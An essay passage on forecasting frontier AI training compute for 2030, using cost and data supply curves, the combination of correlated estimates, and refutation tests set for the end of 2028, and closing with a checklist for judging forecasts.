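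Recent purchases show the price of training compute. Amazon's $35 billion site in Indiana cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If prices halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the same computing power will cost about $19,000 in early 2030. One H100-equivalent performs about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP in nine months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. At the 2030 price, each $100 billion of hardware therefore allows a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP.

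The next table adds the data such a run would need at 20 tokens per parameter and compares it with an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens of public text.

| Training run (FLOP) | Cost of hardware | Tokens needed | Multiple of the public text stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁸ | $50 billion | 410 trillion | 1 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | $200 billion | 820 trillion | 2 |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | $500 billion | 1.3 quadrillion | 3 |
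| 3.5 × 10³⁰ | $3.5 trillion | 3.4 quadrillion | 9 |

The last row shows the original extrapolation. The compute it projects would cost more than a tenth of annual US economic output. The developer could reuse the chips afterwards, but someone would still have to buy them upfront.

As the right-hand column shows, data quality starts to matter above 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because larger runs would need images, video, synthetic text or more repetition, and these may be worth less per token. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects an earlier shortage, with a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 having 4.5 times too little data. It describes how much of the benefit of the extra compute will remain as unclear.

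To make a forecast from the supply curve, we also need to estimate how much a developer will spend. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars if trends continue, and thinks AI companies' revenue could grow enough to justify it. Spending trends alone aren't enough to make this estimate, because if OpenAI tripled its $50 billion of compute spending every year, it would spend $4 trillion in 2030. As an illustration, suppose the central estimate for one run is $200 billion of hardware, with a 90% range of $50 billion to $1 trillion. The supply curve then gives 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁰, compared with 5 × 10²⁹ from the trend.

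The upper part of any supply curve is the least reliable, because nobody has yet bought that much. A developer who ordered 26 million H100-equivalents at once would push up the price of memory and packaging, so the larger runs probably cost more than the table shows. Some curves also end abruptly, as the one for North Sea oil did.

### Combine methods that can fail separately

Averaging two estimates reduces the error if they tend to be wrong in different ways. If both have a standard error of σ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average has a standard error of

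σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging two equally precise estimates cuts the standard error by 29% if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by less than 3% if the errors are strongly correlated (ρ = 0.9). Adding more methods that share the same assumptions helps little, because they will all be wrong if a shared assumption is wrong.

Moore's law bases its forecasts on time, and Wright's law bases them on production. When production grows exponentially, as it usually does, the two laws give nearly the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their errors and found that in the vast majority of cases they had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two laws is therefore not independent confirmation of a forecast.

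Combining methods works better when they use different information. In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Robert Bordley in which combining a reference class with a model of the project gave a lower error than either alone. That study used simulated decisions, however, and several of the more elaborate combinations in the review have never been compared directly with the plain reference class.

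For the 2030 run, the trend gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the supply curve gives 2 × 10²⁹. Their geometric mean is about 3 × 10²⁹. If their errors were independent, the combined 90% range would be about 9 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10³⁰. But both estimates depend on chips getting cheaper, investors continuing to pay, and a developer wanting to put that much compute into one run, so their errors are probably correlated. With an illustrative correlation of 0.7, the range widens to 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰.

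The assumption about what developers want is the most doubtful. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute for experiments to find better methods before they commit to a long training run. It also reports that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If developers keep finding better uses for their chips, both estimates will be too high.

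A third estimate agrees with the result but should add little confidence, because it also assumes that developers will keep building much larger models on much larger clusters. This estimate comes from the forum post, which forecasts that training compute will grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, from 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Another 15-fold rise by 2030 would bring it to 3 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 2 × 10²⁹ does not belong in the average either, because it estimates the largest feasible run rather than the expected one.

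### Write down what would refute the estimate

A forecaster who decides after the event what counts as a failure can defend almost any estimate, as Modis could by declaring Microsoft a new species. Naming the test in advance prevents this. Ge and colleagues' two-part model was easier to judge because they had said when it would diverge from METR's exponential. The evidence for this step consists of such examples, which show that it makes forecasts easier to check but don't show that it makes them more accurate.

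For the 2030 estimate, a training run includes the initial training and post-training of one model, but not the failed experiments before it or the use of the model afterwards. Without this definition, if a developer shifted towards reinforcement learning, the same model could count as a success or a failure depending on whether post-training was counted.

On a logarithmic chart, straight lines from Grok 4 to the two ends of the 2030 range pass through about 10²⁸ and 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2028. If the largest training run by then is outside these limits, the forecaster should drop the estimate.

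This test is less reliable when developers disclose too little, because Epoch AI then sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A huge run that produced a disappointing model could look like a smaller one.

Power capacity is easier to observe, since satellite images and building permits reveal new data centres. A nine-month run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 7 gigawatts if chips are four times as efficient as the H100 by then. A developer that devoted half its chips to the run would need almost 14 gigawatts in early 2030. If no developer has even 5 gigawatts at the end of 2028, the estimate is probably too high. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is already higher, in the low double digits of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

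Applying too many tests will lead you to reject good forecasts. If a correct forecast has a 10% chance of failing each of three independent tests, it has a 27% chance of failing at least one.

### The estimate after each correction

| Correction | Before (FLOP) | After (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges for the inputs | 3.5 × 10³⁰, no range | 5 × 10²⁹ (9 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰) |
| Backtested width | 5 × 10²⁹ (9 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰) | 5 × 10²⁹ (6 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10³⁰) |
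| Average past error | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹, too few cases for a shift |
| Supply curve | 5 × 10²⁹ from the trend alone | 2 × 10²⁹ (5 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁰) as a separate estimate |
| Combining methods | 5 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ (6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰) |
| Refuting observations | 3 × 10²⁹, no test | 3 × 10²⁹, with tests at the end of 2028 |

Most of the reduction came from knowing that training runs cannot keep getting longer, which no statistical correction would have shown. The final range still covers a factor of more than 30, and a different guess about spending would move its centre.

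### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. What exactly does the estimate measure, and is it about what is possible or what people will do?
2. Which input moves the answer most, and how did the forecaster choose its value?
3. Does the forecast reach further into the future than the data reach into the past?
4. Has anyone backtested the method over a similar distance, with the failures included?
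5. If the forecaster shifted the estimate for past errors, how many cases support the shift, and did they involve the same method and quantity?
6. At what price and quality would the stated amount be available?
7. If several estimates agree, which data and assumptions do they share?
8. What observation, by what date, would make the forecaster give up the estimate?
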